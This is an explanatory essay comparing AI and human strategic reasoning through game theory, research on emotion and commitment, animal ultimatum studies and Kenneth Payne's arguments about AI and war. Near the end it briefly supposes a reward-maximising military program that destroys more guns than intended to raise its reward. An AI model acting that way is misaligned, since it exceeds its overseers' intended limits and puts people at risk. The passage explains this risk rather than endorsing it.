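# Does AI strategic reasoning differ in kind from human strategic reasoning?

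## What is strategic reasoning, and what would count as a difference in kind?

Strategic reasoning is choosing what to do when the result also depends on what others choose, and they are reasoning about you. Generals, poker players and parents negotiating bedtime all do it. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out its mathematics, game theory, in 1944. Computer programs now reason strategically too, and a debate that began in war studies is about whether they do it the way people do, only better or worse, or in a different way.

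A difference in kind is one that more skill, data or speed on either side would not remove. If one chess player looks three moves ahead and another looks six, practice may close the gap, so the difference is one of degree. This definition is harder to apply than to state, because "strategic reasoning" covers several things that can vary separately.

### A chase across three bridges

Kicking a rock down a hill takes some knowledge of the rock and the slope. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* points out that kicking a person down the hill is different, because the person may see the kick coming and respond. The same entry uses a small game to show how quickly reasoning about such responses gets difficult.

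A man wants to cross a river that has three bridges. One is safe, one has falling rocks that give him a 10% chance of dying, and one has cobras that give him a 20% chance of dying. If he is alone, he takes the safe bridge. Now suppose a pursuer with a gun is on the far bank. She will shoot him if she is waiting at the bridge he picks, and otherwise he faces only the rocks or the cobras. She will expect him at the safe bridge, so perhaps he should risk the rocks. But she can work that out as well as he can, so perhaps he should risk the cobras, and she can work that out too. If he has an argument for choosing one particular bridge, she can follow the same argument and wait for him there.

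Two concepts help resolve this circular reasoning. A *best response* is the action that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the others do. If the pursuer were certain to stand at the safe bridge, the fugitive's best response would be to take the rocks, but then her best response would be to move there, which would change his again. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which each is a best response to the rest. No pair of fixed choices is an equilibrium here, but there is one in which both players choose at random. Suppose he cares only about surviving and she cares only that he dies, whether she shoots him or a snake bites him. Then he should take the safe bridge about 30% of the time, the rocks 33% and the cobras 37%, while she waits at those bridges about 40%, 34% and 26% of the time. Given her probabilities, he survives just under 60% of the time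 whichever bridge he takes, and given his, she does equally well wherever she stands, so neither can gain by changing strategy.

(It looks odd that he should favour the cobras. But a gun adds less at a bridge where the snakes may do the job anyway, so he can go there more often before it is worth her while to watch it.)

### The prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. New World Encyclopedia's *Prisoner's dilemma* gives these points, with the row player's first:

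| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the other player cooperates, defecting earns 5 instead of 3. If the other defects, defecting earns 1 instead of 0. Defecting is therefore the best response to either choice, so both players defect and get 1 point each, when they could have had 3 each. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium. Letting the players talk first does not help, since each would still gain by breaking any promise they made.

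Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher discussed puzzles like the prisoner's dilemma in 1950 at the RAND Corporation, which was interested in game theory partly for its bearing on nuclear strategy. The game requires very little reasoning about other minds. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, a player can conclude that they should defect knowing only their own payoffs. Shallow reasoning about the opponent is therefore a poor explanation when a person or a program cooperates in a single round. More natural explanations are what the player wants, or a belief that more rounds will follow.

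### Threats, and reasoning from the end

*Game Theory* (Turocy and von Stengel, 2003) defines *backward induction* as a technique for solving games in which players take turns and can see everything that has happened so far. The solver finds the best choice at the last move, takes it as given, then does the same for the move before it, and so on back to the start.

The ultimatum game is one of the shortest games to which this reasoning applies. One player proposes how to split a sum, say ten coins. The other accepts or rejects the offer, and if they reject it, both get nothing. The reasoning starts from the end, with the responder's choice. A responder who cares only about coins will accept even one, because one is more than none. The proposer foresees this, so they offer one and keep nine.

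Suppose the responder announces beforehand that she will reject anything below four coins. A *credible threat* is one that the player would have reason to carry out when the moment came. Hers is not credible, because if she were offered one coin, rejecting it would cost her that coin. She could make it credible by *commitment*, which means binding herself in advance to an action she would later prefer not to take. The standard example is Cortez, who in the usual telling burned his ships after landing in Mexico so that his soldiers could not retreat and the Aztecs knew it. Her threat would also be credible without commitment if she preferred getting nothing to being cheated, and a proposer who knew this would offer more.

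### Guessing two-thirds of the average

That last step, the proposer knowing the responder, requires *theory of mind*, the ability to work out what another agent believes, wants and intends. Harré (2022), in *What Can Game Theory Tell Us about an AI ‘Theory of Mind’?*, distinguishes this from recording how often an opponent makes each move and responding to the frequencies. A player using theory of mind supposes that the opponent has some internal structure, including a model of the player, and reasons about that. My model of your goals may therefore contain your model of mine. Harré also describes a 2004 brain-imaging study by Rilling and colleagues in which people played the prisoner's dilemma and the ultimatum game. Brain regions associated with theory of mind were active when participants believed they were playing against a computer, but more strongly active when they believed they were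 playing against a person.

How deep does the nesting go? There is a game that puts a number on it. Everyone in a large group names a number between 0 and 100, and the prize goes to whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average. *Level-k reasoning* is a model of how players might choose. A level-0 player does not reason about the others at all. A level-k player assumes that everybody else is at level k−1 and best-responds to that. Let level-0 players average 50, either because they pick at random or because 50 is the number that comes to mind. Then:

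- level 1 answers 50 × 2/3, or about 33.3
- level 2 answers 33.3 × 2/3, or about 22.2
- level 3 answers about 14.8
- level k answers 50 × (2/3)^k, which first drops below 1 at level 10

The sequence approaches 0, the game's only Nash equilibrium. Nagel (1995) gives a short argument for this in *Unraveling in Guessing Games*. In any supposed equilibrium where somebody names a positive number, two-thirds of the average must be lower than the highest number named, so the player who named it would do better by going lower. The same argument then applies to the numbers that remain.

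Playing this game well means reasoning one step further than the other players actually do, so a higher level does not always mean more skill. In Nagel's first rounds, few people went beyond the second step and the best answer was about 25. A player who reasoned flawlessly and announced 0 would almost certainly have won nothing.

### Four places where two strategists can differ

Two strategists can differ in what they want, how they compute, what they do, and the situation they are in. Even in fairly simple cases, they can differ in some of these ways but not others.

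First, players can differ in what they want. Suppose one player in the prisoner's dilemma counts the other's points as equal to their own. If the other cooperates, cooperating is worth 6 to this player and defecting 5. If the other defects, cooperating is worth 5 and defecting 2. So this player always cooperates. A player who always defects has done the same kind of sum, but an observer who saw only the moves might conclude that one of them could not reason.

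Changing the game can also change how someone plays, even if nothing changes inside the player. When the guessing game has only two players, the lower number always wins, so 0 is a safe choice that requires no theory of mind. When the same two players repeat the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation may become the better choice, because each can punish a defection in a later round.

Computation and behaviour are the pair that cause the most trouble, because different computations can produce the same behaviour. Suppose the fraction in the guessing game is one-half. A level-1 player imagines a typical crowd averaging 50 and answers 25. Another player doesn't imagine a crowd and instead rules out unreasonable answers. The average cannot exceed 100, so no answer above 50 makes sense, and if nobody answers above 50, no answer above 25 makes sense. This player stops there and also answers 25. Further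 steps would not help to tell the two apart, since both continue through 12.5 and 6.25. This is one reason Nagel also ran the game with two-thirds, where the player who starts from 50 gets 33.3 and then 22.2, while elimination from 100 gives 66.7, 44.4 and 29.6.

The same reasoning can also produce different choices. A level-1 player answers 25 when the fraction is one-half, 33.3 when it is two-thirds and 66.7 when it is four-thirds, each time by multiplying 50 by the fraction. Choices can vary even when the game stays the same. The fugitive who picks his route by lottery can take the rocks on Monday and the safe bridge on Tuesday without reasoning any differently.

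When a group's answers fall over several rounds, the players may be reasoning more deeply, or they may simply be adjusting to earlier results. Nagel preferred the second explanation for her players' later rounds. On this account, someone who aimed too high last time, relative to the previous average, aims lower the next time, without working out a best response to anybody's beliefs.

Game theorists disagree about whether their subject should explain how players reason or only how they behave. On one reading, which goes back to the economist Paul Samuelson, an agent's utility is whatever its behaviour consistently makes more likely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this reading is attractive because the theory then covers a bear, a bee or a firm as well as a person. But two players who always make the same choices are then identical in the theory, however differently they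 compute. On the other reading, game theory tries to explain strategic reasoning, so it matters a great deal whether a player got to 25 by picturing a crowd. People who ask whether machines reason differently in kind have usually taken the second reading, often without noticing, but then offer evidence that bears only on the first.

### Three tests for a difference in kind

Given the definition of a difference in kind, we can test for one by making the players more capable and seeing whether the difference goes away. If a program stops at level 1 because it has little time to compute, but reaches level 4 when it has more, its earlier difference from a level-4 player was one of degree.

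On its own, the capability test is too broad. A player who values both sides' points will keep cooperating however fast they compute, and one who always defects will keep defecting. By this test the two would be different kinds of strategist, which is not what most people mean when they ask about machines. Nobody can test unlimited capability either, so an experiment can show at most that a gap persisted over the range the experimenters tried.

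A second test is whether predicting the player requires a different model. One model covers the saint, the miser and everyone between them if it adds to a player's own points some weight times the other player's points, and only the weight varies. With the payoffs above, cooperation is the better move whatever the other player does if the weight is above two-thirds, and defection is if the weight is below one-quarter. A single number can also represent errors. In the quantal response models that Harré discusses, the probability of a move is proportional to exp(β × expected payoff), where β measures how reliably the player picks the better option. Against an opponent who cooperates half the time, a purely selfish player defects 50% of the time with β = 0, about 82% with β = 1, and about 99% with β = 3. If a machine and a person differ only in β, the weight or k, they differ in degree. If no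 setting of those numbers predicts the machine, and a model with some other structure does, the case for a difference in kind is much stronger.

If a level-k model fails to predict a program's choices, that does not establish a difference in kind, because these models do not always predict people either. Shapiro, Shi and Zillante (2009) varied a guessing game of this family and found that level-k models predicted their human subjects well when everyone had the same information and a strong motive to coordinate. The predictions were significantly worse when subjects had private information or a weaker motive. So if a level-k model fits people in one game but fails for a program in another, the difference between the games may explain the failure. The comparison has to put people and programs in the same game, and it should allow for how much people differ among themselves.

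The remaining test is imitation, or whether one side can pass for the other. A successful imitator has at least the range of behaviour of the player it copies. But the test is informative only in unfamiliar games. A player who has memorised that people tend to say 33 or 22 will do well at the two-thirds game but fail when the fraction is four-thirds, where level-1 and level-2 answers are 66.7 and 88.9. A machine might also copy a human player convincingly while no human could copy the machine. Tools complicate the test further, since a fugitive who cannot produce odds of 30, 33 and 37 in his head can do it with a numbered deck of cards, and it is not obvious whether the cards should count as part of him.

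Successful imitation shows little about process. A large enough table of what a person did in every position would pass for that person but contain no reasoning. The three tests can therefore give different results for the same machine. A claim of a difference in kind is of little use unless it specifies which test the machine is supposed to have met, and whether the difference lies in wants, computation, behaviour or situation.

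### Three kinds of machine

It also matters which machine. Developers have built strategic players in at least three ways.

One way to build an AI that reasons strategically is through search and *self-play*. The developers supply the rules and a score, and the program plays copies of itself very many times, becoming more likely to repeat whatever led to a win. Many such programs also search during play, working through possible continuations in a rough version of backward induction that stops well before the end of the game. In the pure form, the training uses no human games.

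By contrast, developers first train a *language model* to predict human text, then train it further to follow instructions and solve problems. The human text includes military history, advice columns and many game theory textbooks.

Developers also train some systems to imitate people at a particular task. The training data are records of what people did in given positions, and the system scores well when it predicts the move the person made, including blunders. A system meant to imitate weak chess players would therefore fail at its task if it began to play strong chess.

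In the two-thirds game, a self-play program meets only copies of itself, each adjusting to the others, so its answer should fall towards 0, which would lose in a room of ordinary people. An imitator with enough data from such rooms should answer roughly as people do, without needing the equilibrium. The language model's answer is hardest to predict, because its training text very likely contains this exact game, along with the textbook solution and reports of what people really do. It might answer 0, or 22 with an explanation, and in either case an observer could not tell from the number whether the model had worked anything out.

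This is why a claim that holds for one of these machines may be false of another. The claim that a machine has inherited nothing from human strategists is roughly true of a program that learned by self-play, but plainly false of a language model or an imitator. It is fair to expect self-play to find the equilibrium in games like chess, where one side's gain is the other's loss and equilibrium play is a safe guide for both. Most games are not like this. They often have several equilibria, and playing them well means settling on the one the other player expects. People can do this without talking when there is a *focal point*, a solution that stands out to all of them. For example, two people who have lost each other in a station may both go to the big clock. Self-play doesn't teach a program about the clock, but a language model has a decent chance of having learned about it from text.

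The claim "it plays like a person" fails in different cases. An imitator plays like a person by design, but only at the task it was trained on. A language model may play like a person in a bargaining game but not when the same game is presented as a bare table of numbers. The three kinds also overlap, because developers now routinely train language models further by trial and error, rewarding answers that solve the problem whether or not a person would have written them. The more of this training a model has had, the less we can infer from its origin in human text about how it will play.

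## What do evolved emotions do in human strategy?

An ultimatum-game responder who is known to hate being cheated gets better offers than one who cares only about money. Some economists and psychologists think that anger, guilt and love evolved partly because of advantages like this one. If they are right, some behaviour that looks like a lapse in strategic reasoning helps make people hard to exploit.

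### Promises nobody can believe

The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a bargainer can gain by giving up options. In one of his examples, a kidnapper who has lost his nerve would like to let his victim go, but fears that the victim will identify him to the police. The victim swears to keep quiet. Both would be better off if the kidnapper could believe this, but once the victim is free he has no reason to keep his word. Schelling suggested that the victim hand over evidence of some crime of his own, or commit one on the spot if he has nothing to confess. The kidnapper could then expose him if he talked, so the victim would have a reason to stay silent.

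In *On the Emotions as Guarantors of Threats and Promises* (1987), the economist Jack Hirshleifer argued that emotions can bind people from inside, as contracts, burnt ships and compromising photographs do from outside. He separated affections, such as love and hatred, which people feel towards someone regardless of what that person does, from passions, such as anger and gratitude, which respond to what the person has just done. A passion suits a threat well because the other side can avoid provoking it. It also has to be hard to control, because nobody would have reason to fear anger that people could switch off whenever revenge would harm them.

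The same argument applies to promises. Collins, in *Emotions*, uses the example of guilt. Someone who would feel bad about cheating is safer to do business with, so more people will do business with them. Pinker (1997), in *How the Mind Works*, extends the argument to love. A partner who chose you by sensibly comparing candidates would have the same reason to leave you when a better one came along, so a partner who cannot help loving you is safer to commit to.

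### The $200 briefcase

Robert Frank, another economist, gave the best-known version in *Passions within Reason* (1988). Jones owns a $200 leather briefcase, and Smith wants it. If Smith steals it, Jones can take him to court. Jones will get the briefcase back and Smith will spend 60 days in jail, but Jones will lose $300 in earnings by spending the day in court.

Backward induction starts with Jones's choice after the theft. He is $200 down if he does nothing and $300 down if he goes to court. A Jones who counts only dollars therefore does nothing, and Smith, who can work this out, takes the briefcase even if Jones has warned him beforehand. But suppose that Jones has a temper, and that letting a thief get away with it would feel worse to him than losing another $100. Then he will go to court if Smith steals the briefcase, so Smith leaves it alone and Jones never has to pay for a lawsuit.

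Even a small chance that Jones will react angrily can deter Smith. Suppose Smith would pay $5,000 to avoid 60 days in jail. Stealing gains him $200 if Jones is calm and costs him $5,000 if Jones is angry, so it stops being worthwhile once the chance of anger passes 200/5,200, or about 4%.

Anger can also lose Jones money, because some thieves are drunk, desperate or bad at reading people and will steal from him anyway. Each such theft costs him $300, where a calm man would lose $200. On these figures, his temper saves him money only if it deters more than one theft in three.

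A calm Jones might get the same result by building a reputation. If he expects to live among many Smiths, he could prosecute the first one as an investment. Frank replied that people give too much weight to whatever is in front of them. Jones must pay the $300 now, while the benefits of a reputation come later. He also feels anger now, so it can outweigh the cost. Among people who deal with each other repeatedly, anger therefore partly makes up for human impatience, and a patient player would have less use for it. In a single meeting between strangers, with nobody watching, patience doesn't help and the original argument still holds.

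### Telling the angry from the bluffers

A temper protects Jones only if Smith can tell that he has one. If looking angry were easy, calm people would do it too, and thieves would learn to ignore angry faces. So Frank emphasized signals that are hard to produce on purpose: blushing, changes in the voice, and movements of facial muscles that most people cannot control.

*The Emotional Moves of a Rational Actor* (Reed and DeScioli, 2017) traces this theory from its origins in game theory through evolutionary biology to laboratory tests. In one such test, from 2014, Reed, DeScioli and Pinker showed proposers in an ultimatum game a film clip of the responder's face along with a written demand. An angry face raised offers when the responder demanded 70% of the money, but not when the responder demanded half, a demand proposers would probably have believed anyway. This is roughly what the theory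 predicts. It shows that anger can make a doubtful threat more credible today, but not that anger evolved to do so. *Credible Threats* (2025) presents a theory in which even spoken threats can have large effects, through beliefs and emotions, where standard analyses predict none.

Frank also modelled what happens when mimics appear. In his model, people pair up to do business. Two honest partners earn 4 each, and two cheats earn 2 each. When a cheat pairs with an honest partner, the cheat earns 6 and the honest partner earns 0.

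- If nobody can tell who is honest and pairs form at random, a cheat earns exactly 2 more than an honest person on average, whatever the mix. Honesty dies out.
- If everybody can tell at no cost, honest people deal only with each other and earn 4, while the cheats are left with 2. Cheating dies out.
- If telling the difference takes effort worth 1, an honest person who checks earns 3. One who doesn't check earns 4 times the honest share of the population, so checking is worth the effort only when that share is below 75%.

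In the third case, the population settles at 75% honest. When the share is lower, honest people check whether others are honest and do better than the cheats. When it is higher, they stop checking and the cheats do better, so some people always mimic the signal, though it remains useful.

Richard Nixon deliberately pretended to be volatile. Collins quotes him explaining his "Madman Theory" to an aide: he wanted the North Vietnamese to believe he might do anything to end the war. In October 1969 his administration put American nuclear forces on a secret alert that Soviet intelligence was supposed to notice. The alert brought no visible concessions, possibly because his opponents had seen enough of Nixon to suspect he was pretending.

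### When calculation gives out

The fugitive at the three bridges could go on for ever working out what his pursuer expects him to expect. People do stop, and one theory is that they stop because of their feelings. In *Descartes' Error* (1994), the neurologist Antonio Damasio described a patient with damage to the *ventromedial prefrontal cortex*, a region low in the middle of the front of the brain. When Damasio offered him two dates for his next appointment, the patient spent nearly half an hour listing reasons for and against each, from other engagements to the likely weather, until Damasio told him to come on the second date. *Human lesion studies of ventromedial prefrontal cortex* (Schneider and Koenigs, 2017) notes that early case studies of such patients found profound changes in personality and behaviour.

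Damasio proposed that past outcomes leave traces as bodily reactions, which he called *somatic markers*. When a person considers an option like one that went badly before, the reaction returns and eliminates the option before any careful reasoning starts. Predicted feelings are different. Rick and Loewenstein (2008), in *The Role of Emotion in Economic Behavior*, call them *expected emotions* and point out that at the moment of choice they are only thoughts about the future. Jones's expected annoyance can go into a payoff table next to his lost earnings, but a somatic marker is a feeling he has while choosing, and it affects which options he considers.

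The main evidence came from a gambling task that Damasio, Antoine Bechara and their colleagues designed. Players draw cards from four decks. Two decks pay $100 a card, but occasional losses leave the player $250 down for every ten cards. The other two pay $50 a card and leave the player $250 up. In a 1997 experiment, healthy players began to avoid the bad decks, and to sweat slightly when about to reach for one, before they could explain why. Patients with ventromedial damage did not sweat in anticipation and kept choosing the bad decks, some even after working out which ones were bad.

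Critics have challenged nearly every step of this argument. Tiago Maia and James McClelland (2004) questioned players in more detail and found that those who chose well could usually already say which decks were better. Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah (2005) noted that the bad decks look good at first because the big losses come later. When they reordered the cards so that the losses came early, patients with this damage did about as well as healthy people, which suggests that their trouble was in unlearning a first impression. Other researchers found that people with a nerve disease that blocks most bodily arousal performed the task normally. The claim that feedback from the body guides people's choices has fared worst, while the claim that the brain region helps people value their options has held up much better.

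Later studies make the patients look less irrational than Damasio's account suggests. Yu, Dana and Kable (2022), in *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences*, had patients choose repeatedly among artworks, chocolate bars and gambles. Their choices varied more than other people's, but their underlying preferences were transitive, so someone who preferred A to B and B to C also preferred A to C. In a quantal response model, this greater variability is a lower β, which is a difference of degree. Manohar, Lockwood and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced decision bias and more rational decision making*, studied 17 people with damage on one side of the medial prefrontal cortex and one person with ventromedial damage on both sides. Participants had to pick the likelier winner of two options and then bet on it. Healthy people's previous bets influenced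 their next ones, and damage reduced this bias. None of these tasks involved an opponent, though.

### Why people turn down money

In *The Neural Basis of Economic Decision-Making in the Ultimatum Game* (2003), Alan Sanfey and colleagues scanned the brains of 19 responders. Each received ten offers that they believed came from ten different people, and ten from a computer. Half of the offers split $10 evenly, and the rest gave the responder between $1 and $3.

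People rejected low offers more often when they came from a person. Low offers also produced more activity in the anterior insula, a region associated with disgust and other unpleasant states. This activity was greater when a person had made the offer, and participants who showed more of it rejected more offers. The experiment became the standard evidence that anger or disgust makes people turn down money.

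That reading has some problems. The insula is active in many states besides disgust, so its activity alone cannot show what someone felt. *Social Influences on Inequity Aversion in Children* points out that Sanfey's participants also rejected many of the computer's offers, and it is hard to see whom they were punishing. *A review of neuroeconomic gameplay in psychiatric disorders* also reports meta-analyses in which unfair offers activated regions involved in cognition and reward as well as those involved in emotion.

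In *Irrational economic decision-making after ventromedial prefrontal damage*, Koenigs and Tranel (2007) gave participants offers from 22 proposers, each splitting $10. Patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region that handles emotion, rejected offers of $3, $2 or $1 more often than the comparison groups did. If emotion causes rejections, these patients should have rejected less often. Koenigs and Tranel concluded that the region normally keeps anger under control, and that damage weakens this control.

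But the same kind of damage has also led people to pick the coldly utilitarian answer to moral dilemmas, such as pushing a man in front of a runaway trolley to save others. *The role of social cognition in decision making* sets the two results side by side and concludes that a simple account in terms of more or less emotion does not work. (The dilemmas were hypothetical, which may matter. Nobody got pushed.)

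Moretti, Dragone and di Pellegrino tested a different explanation in *Reward and Social Valuation Deficits Following Ventromedial Prefrontal Damage*. Perhaps the patients felt no angrier than anyone else but cared less about money they couldn't see. In the usual experiment, the money is a number on a screen, and the responder gets it at the end of the session. The researchers compared seven patients with six people who had brain damage elsewhere and 14 healthy people. Everyone played 18 rounds for €10 under each of three conditions. In one, the offers appeared on the screen as usual. In another, the proposer also handed over an envelope with the cash that the responder would get by accepting. In the third, a computer generated the offers at random.

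The patients again rejected more unfair offers than the others did when the money was shown as numbers on a screen, but they accepted unfair offers at a normal rate when the money was cash in an envelope. If uncontrolled anger had caused the rejections, the patients should have rejected more of the cash offers too, so this is decent evidence for the money explanation, although there were only seven patients. The patients also treated the computer's unfair offers like a person's, while the comparison groups did not. This region seems to help people weigh both distant money and who is offering it. Messimeris, Levy and Le Bouc (2023) say in *Economic and social values in the brain* that it is still unclear whether a single mechanism covers both.

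The evidence on self-control is also mixed. In *Cognitive Control and Individual Differences in Economic Ultimatum Decision-Making*, people with more self-control were more likely to accept unequal splits, as one would expect if reason has to restrain anger. But when Daria Knoch and colleagues (2006) used magnetic pulses to disrupt a part of the right prefrontal cortex that people use for self-control, participants accepted more unfair offers, while still calling them unfair. This suggests that rejecting the money can also take self-control.

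Emotion changes how people play, but it does not by itself explain why a responder rejects an offer. Her decision depends at least on how much the money matters to her, how much she minds the unfairness, and what she thinks the proposer intended. Economists can express her dislike of unfairness as a loss of α points of satisfaction for every dollar by which the proposer ends up ahead. An offer of $2 out of $10 puts the proposer $6 ahead, so it is worth 2 − 6α to her, and she rejects it if α is above one-third. A similar weight can represent a player's guilt at being ahead. *Economic Games Quantify Diminished Sense of Guilt* used a model of this type and found that six patients with ventromedial damage had normal expectations about what others would do but different preferences, acting as if they felt less guilt than other people.

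A formula like this leaves out intention. It gives the same answer whether the $2 comes from a person or a machine, but people's answers depend on which it is.

### What chimpanzees accept

Armin Falk, Ernst Fehr and Urs Fischbacher (2003) showed how much intention matters by giving proposers only two options. One was always to keep 8 and give 2. The other varied. Jensen, Call and Tomasello (2007), in *Chimpanzees Are Rational Maximizers in an Ultimatum Game*, then ran the same four games with 11 chimpanzees and raisins. The proposer pulled one of two trays halfway towards the cages, and the responder could pull it the rest of the way or leave it, in which case neither ate. The figures show how often responders rejected the 8/2 split:

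| The proposer could have offered instead (self/other) | People | Chimpanzees |
|---|---|---|
| 5/5 | 44% | 5% |
| 2/8 | 27% | 7% |
| 8/2 (no real choice) | 18% | 11% |
| 10/0 | 9% | 14% |

People minded the 8/2 split most when the proposer had passed over a fair one, and hardly at all when the alternative was worse. The chimpanzees accepted it nearly every time, and the small differences between their games were not statistically reliable. They didn't seem upset either, with displays or tantrums in under 2% of trials, compared with 40% in an earlier experiment where the same animals had food taken from them.

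Calling the chimpanzees "rational maximizers" may be generous, since they also accepted 56% of offers that gave them nothing. Jensen and colleagues found that the animals had trouble not pulling a rod within reach, even when pulling it got them no food. To reject an offer, a chimpanzee had to sit still for a minute, and in a later experiment, people who had to wait a minute to refuse also accepted most offers.

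In *Chimpanzees Play the Ultimatum Game* (2013), Proctor, Williamson and colleagues used tokens instead of trays. One token gave each chimpanzee three banana slices, and the other gave the proposer five and the partner one. With a passive partner, the four proposers chose the equal token between 0% and 17% of the time. This rose to between 58% and 92% when the partner had to hand the token to the experimenter before either could eat. The researchers concluded that chimpanzees share the human preference for fair splits.

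That conclusion is shaky. No partner ever refused a token, and nobody had taught them that they could. Henrich and Silk (2013), in *Interpretative problems with chimpanzee ultimatum game*, argued that the new arrangement may have confused the proposers, which would push them towards choosing each token about half the time. Proposers chose the equal token more often than chance in only two of the four pairings, and those two pairings were the same two animals with their roles swapped. The wider evidence is also against Proctor. Ritov, Völter and colleagues (2024), in *No evidence for inequity aversion in non-human animals*, pooled the raw data of 23 studies, with 60,430 observations of 18 species, and found no sign that animals refuse a reward because a partner is getting a better one. The pooled studies used tasks in which animals accept or reject a reward, so the result does not rule out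 a sense of fairness that shows up in other ways.

Chimpanzees can bargain. In *Chimpanzees and bonobos use social leverage in an ultimatum game*, Sánchez-Amaro and Rossano (2021) gave some responders a second source of food, better than a selfish offer but worse than a generous one. With this alternative, the apes turned down selfish offers, and proposers made better ones. The researchers thought it more likely that proposers had learned from earlier refusals than that they had foreseen them. *Chimpanzees engage in competitive altruism in a triadic ultimatum game* (Sánchez-Amaro, Maurits and Haun, 2024) found that chimpanzees raised their offers over time when two of them competed for one responder. Apes refuse offers when refusing gets them more food, but there is little evidence so far that they refuse when doing so leaves them with less, as Jones does when he takes Smith to court. How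 much of that human willingness is inherited and how much is learned is a separate question, since people's offers and rejections vary a great deal between societies.

### Anger, fear and confidence in decisions about war

Kenneth Payne, a scholar of strategy at King's College London, argues that machines will make war differently from people, largely because evolved emotions shape how people make it. The evidence that emotions have this effect is mostly indirect, because researchers can't randomly assign emotions to heads of government. Jennifer Lerner and colleagues did something close to this with 973 ordinary Americans in late 2001, prompting some to dwell on what made them angry about the September 11 attacks and others on what made them afraid. Although both emotions are unpleasant, the angry group thought further attacks less likely than the fearful group did. The angry group also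 preferred harsher policies.

Overconfidence has a similar effect to anger. Dominic Johnson, Rose McDermott and colleagues (2006) had people play a war game in which they led fictional countries in a dispute over resources. Players overestimated how well they would do, and those who overestimated most were more likely to attack without provocation. Men were more overconfident than women and attacked more. Testosterone did not predict overconfidence when men and women were analyzed separately, so the hormone may have played no role.

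In *Strategic Instincts* (2020), Johnson argues that such biases can still win wars. He credits overconfidence with keeping George Washington's side fighting when a realistic estimate of its chances might have led it to surrender. He also treats British appeasement in the 1930s as a failure to show a normal human bias, the readiness to see hostile intent in an opponent's actions. But it is easy to pick such cases once the outcome is known, and many overconfident rebels have been executed.

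A model that Johnson published with James Fowler in 2011 is more convincing. Suppose that fighting for a prize uses up resources worth a quarter of the prize, win or lose. Fighting is then worthwhile on average whenever the chance of winning is above one-quarter. Someone who fights only when he thinks he is the stronger side will stay out of every contest where his chances are between a quarter and a half. Exaggerating his own strength gets him into some of those fights. But overconfidence in this model only makes up for a crude decision rule, and a player who compared his chances with one-quarter would do as well or better without it.

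The desire for revenge is hard to replace with calculation. Once an enemy's missiles have destroyed a country, firing back saves nobody in it. A government that cared only about consequences for its own people might not retaliate, and an enemy who knew this would have less to fear. *Blunt Not the Heart, Enrage It* (McDermott, Lopez and Hatemi, 2017) argues that the threat of nuclear retaliation is believable because everyone expects the survivors to want revenge. The Soviet Union also relied on technology, introducing a system in the 1980s called Perimeter that was designed to get launch orders to its missiles even if the leadership in Moscow was dead.

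## Would a strategist without emotions or a body make a different kind of strategy?

Most new weapons change what people can do to each other in a war. Payne (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence*, an article for the journal *Survival*, argued that AI would also change the kind of mind that decides what to do. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. Strategy is a matter of psychology. It consists of judging risks, guessing what rivals intend and working out how hard they will fight.
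2. Human psychology is evolved, embodied and encultured. Natural selection shaped the human mind, bodily feelings such as fear affect how it works, and each society teaches its members how to see a conflict.
3. AI is none of these things.
4. AI will therefore change the essence of strategy, which no earlier weapon has done.

The last step requires a reason not to count nuclear weapons as a revolution in strategy. Bernard Brodie, an American strategist, is supposed to have said on hearing of the atomic bomb that everything he had written was obsolete. The political scientist Robert Jervis later argued that the weapons really were revolutionary, because a country losing a limited war could now destroy the winner at any moment. Payne replied that the people making the threats had the same minds as before and still worried about credibility, misunderstanding and escalation. He devotes a chapter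 to this point in *Strategy, Evolution, and War*, his book from the same year. He counts only two real revolutions in strategy, one that began about 100,000 years ago, when people developed language, empathy and self-reflection, and one that is happening now.

Air University's review of *Strategy, Evolution, and War* lists Kenneth Payne's reasons for expecting *artificial general intelligence*, a machine as flexible as a person, to decide in unfamiliar ways. He expected it to have no survival instinct or need to live in a group, and to look for a perfect solution where a person would accept a decent one. He thought narrower military AI, of the kind already in use, would still follow human strategic logic.

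### Four predictions

People usually mind losing something more than they enjoy gaining it, which psychologists call *loss aversion*. They also take bigger gambles when they are losing. Payne thought both tendencies help defenders, who are fighting to keep what they have. He expected AI to lack these tendencies, which was one of his reasons for thinking it would favour attackers.

Suppose one country holds a province that another wants to take. Both value it at 100, both weigh losses twice as heavily as gains, and each must decide how much it would spend on a war that was sure to secure it. The attacker would spend at most 50, because its costs count double and its gain does not. The defender would spend up to 100, because the cost of the war and the loss of the province both count double. A player without loss aversion would spend up to 100 on either side, so replacing both governments with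 such players would double the attacker's limit and leave the defender's unchanged.

The prediction holds for a player that really lacks loss aversion. But the two players differ only in their loss-aversion number, 2 for the people and 1 for the machine. That number also varies among people, so the difference in this example is one of degree.

Payne also expected machines not to respond to wounded prestige as people do. A government may spend more on recovering a small island than the island is worth, because losing it was humiliating. But a calm government might do the same if other rivals were watching, just as a patient Jones might prosecute the first briefcase thief to deter the rest. So a machine that retaliates after an insult may not have any pride. To tell pride from calculation, an experimenter would have to insult the player when retaliating would leave the player worse off and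 nobody else would ever hear about it.

People tend to *satisfice*, which means taking a good enough option instead of searching for the best one. Payne wrote that AIs do not readily do this. In one sense they do it all the time, since a chess program with ten seconds left plays the best move it has found so far, which may not be the best move on the board. The more worrying case is a machine that never treats a result as good enough to stop. A general ordered to secure a border might stop when the shelling stops, but a program rewarded for security could go on to destroy every gun within range, because each gun destroyed slightly increases its reward.

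If its developers cap the reward so that nothing beyond a ceasefire earns extra, the program may still destroy more guns than the general would. Suppose the ceasefire has a 1% chance of failing, and destroying another battery might reduce that to 0.9%. A program that maximises its average reward will destroy the battery unless it is penalised for doing so. To stop where the general would, it needs either that penalty or a rule that a 99% chance of the ceasefire holding is enough.

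The last prediction is that a program with a fixed goal will keep that goal throughout a war. Payne observed that people, by contrast, often find out what they want, and how badly they want it, only once the fighting has started. For example, a quarrel over fishing rights can become a war about national honour after the first deaths.

### Orders that go out of date

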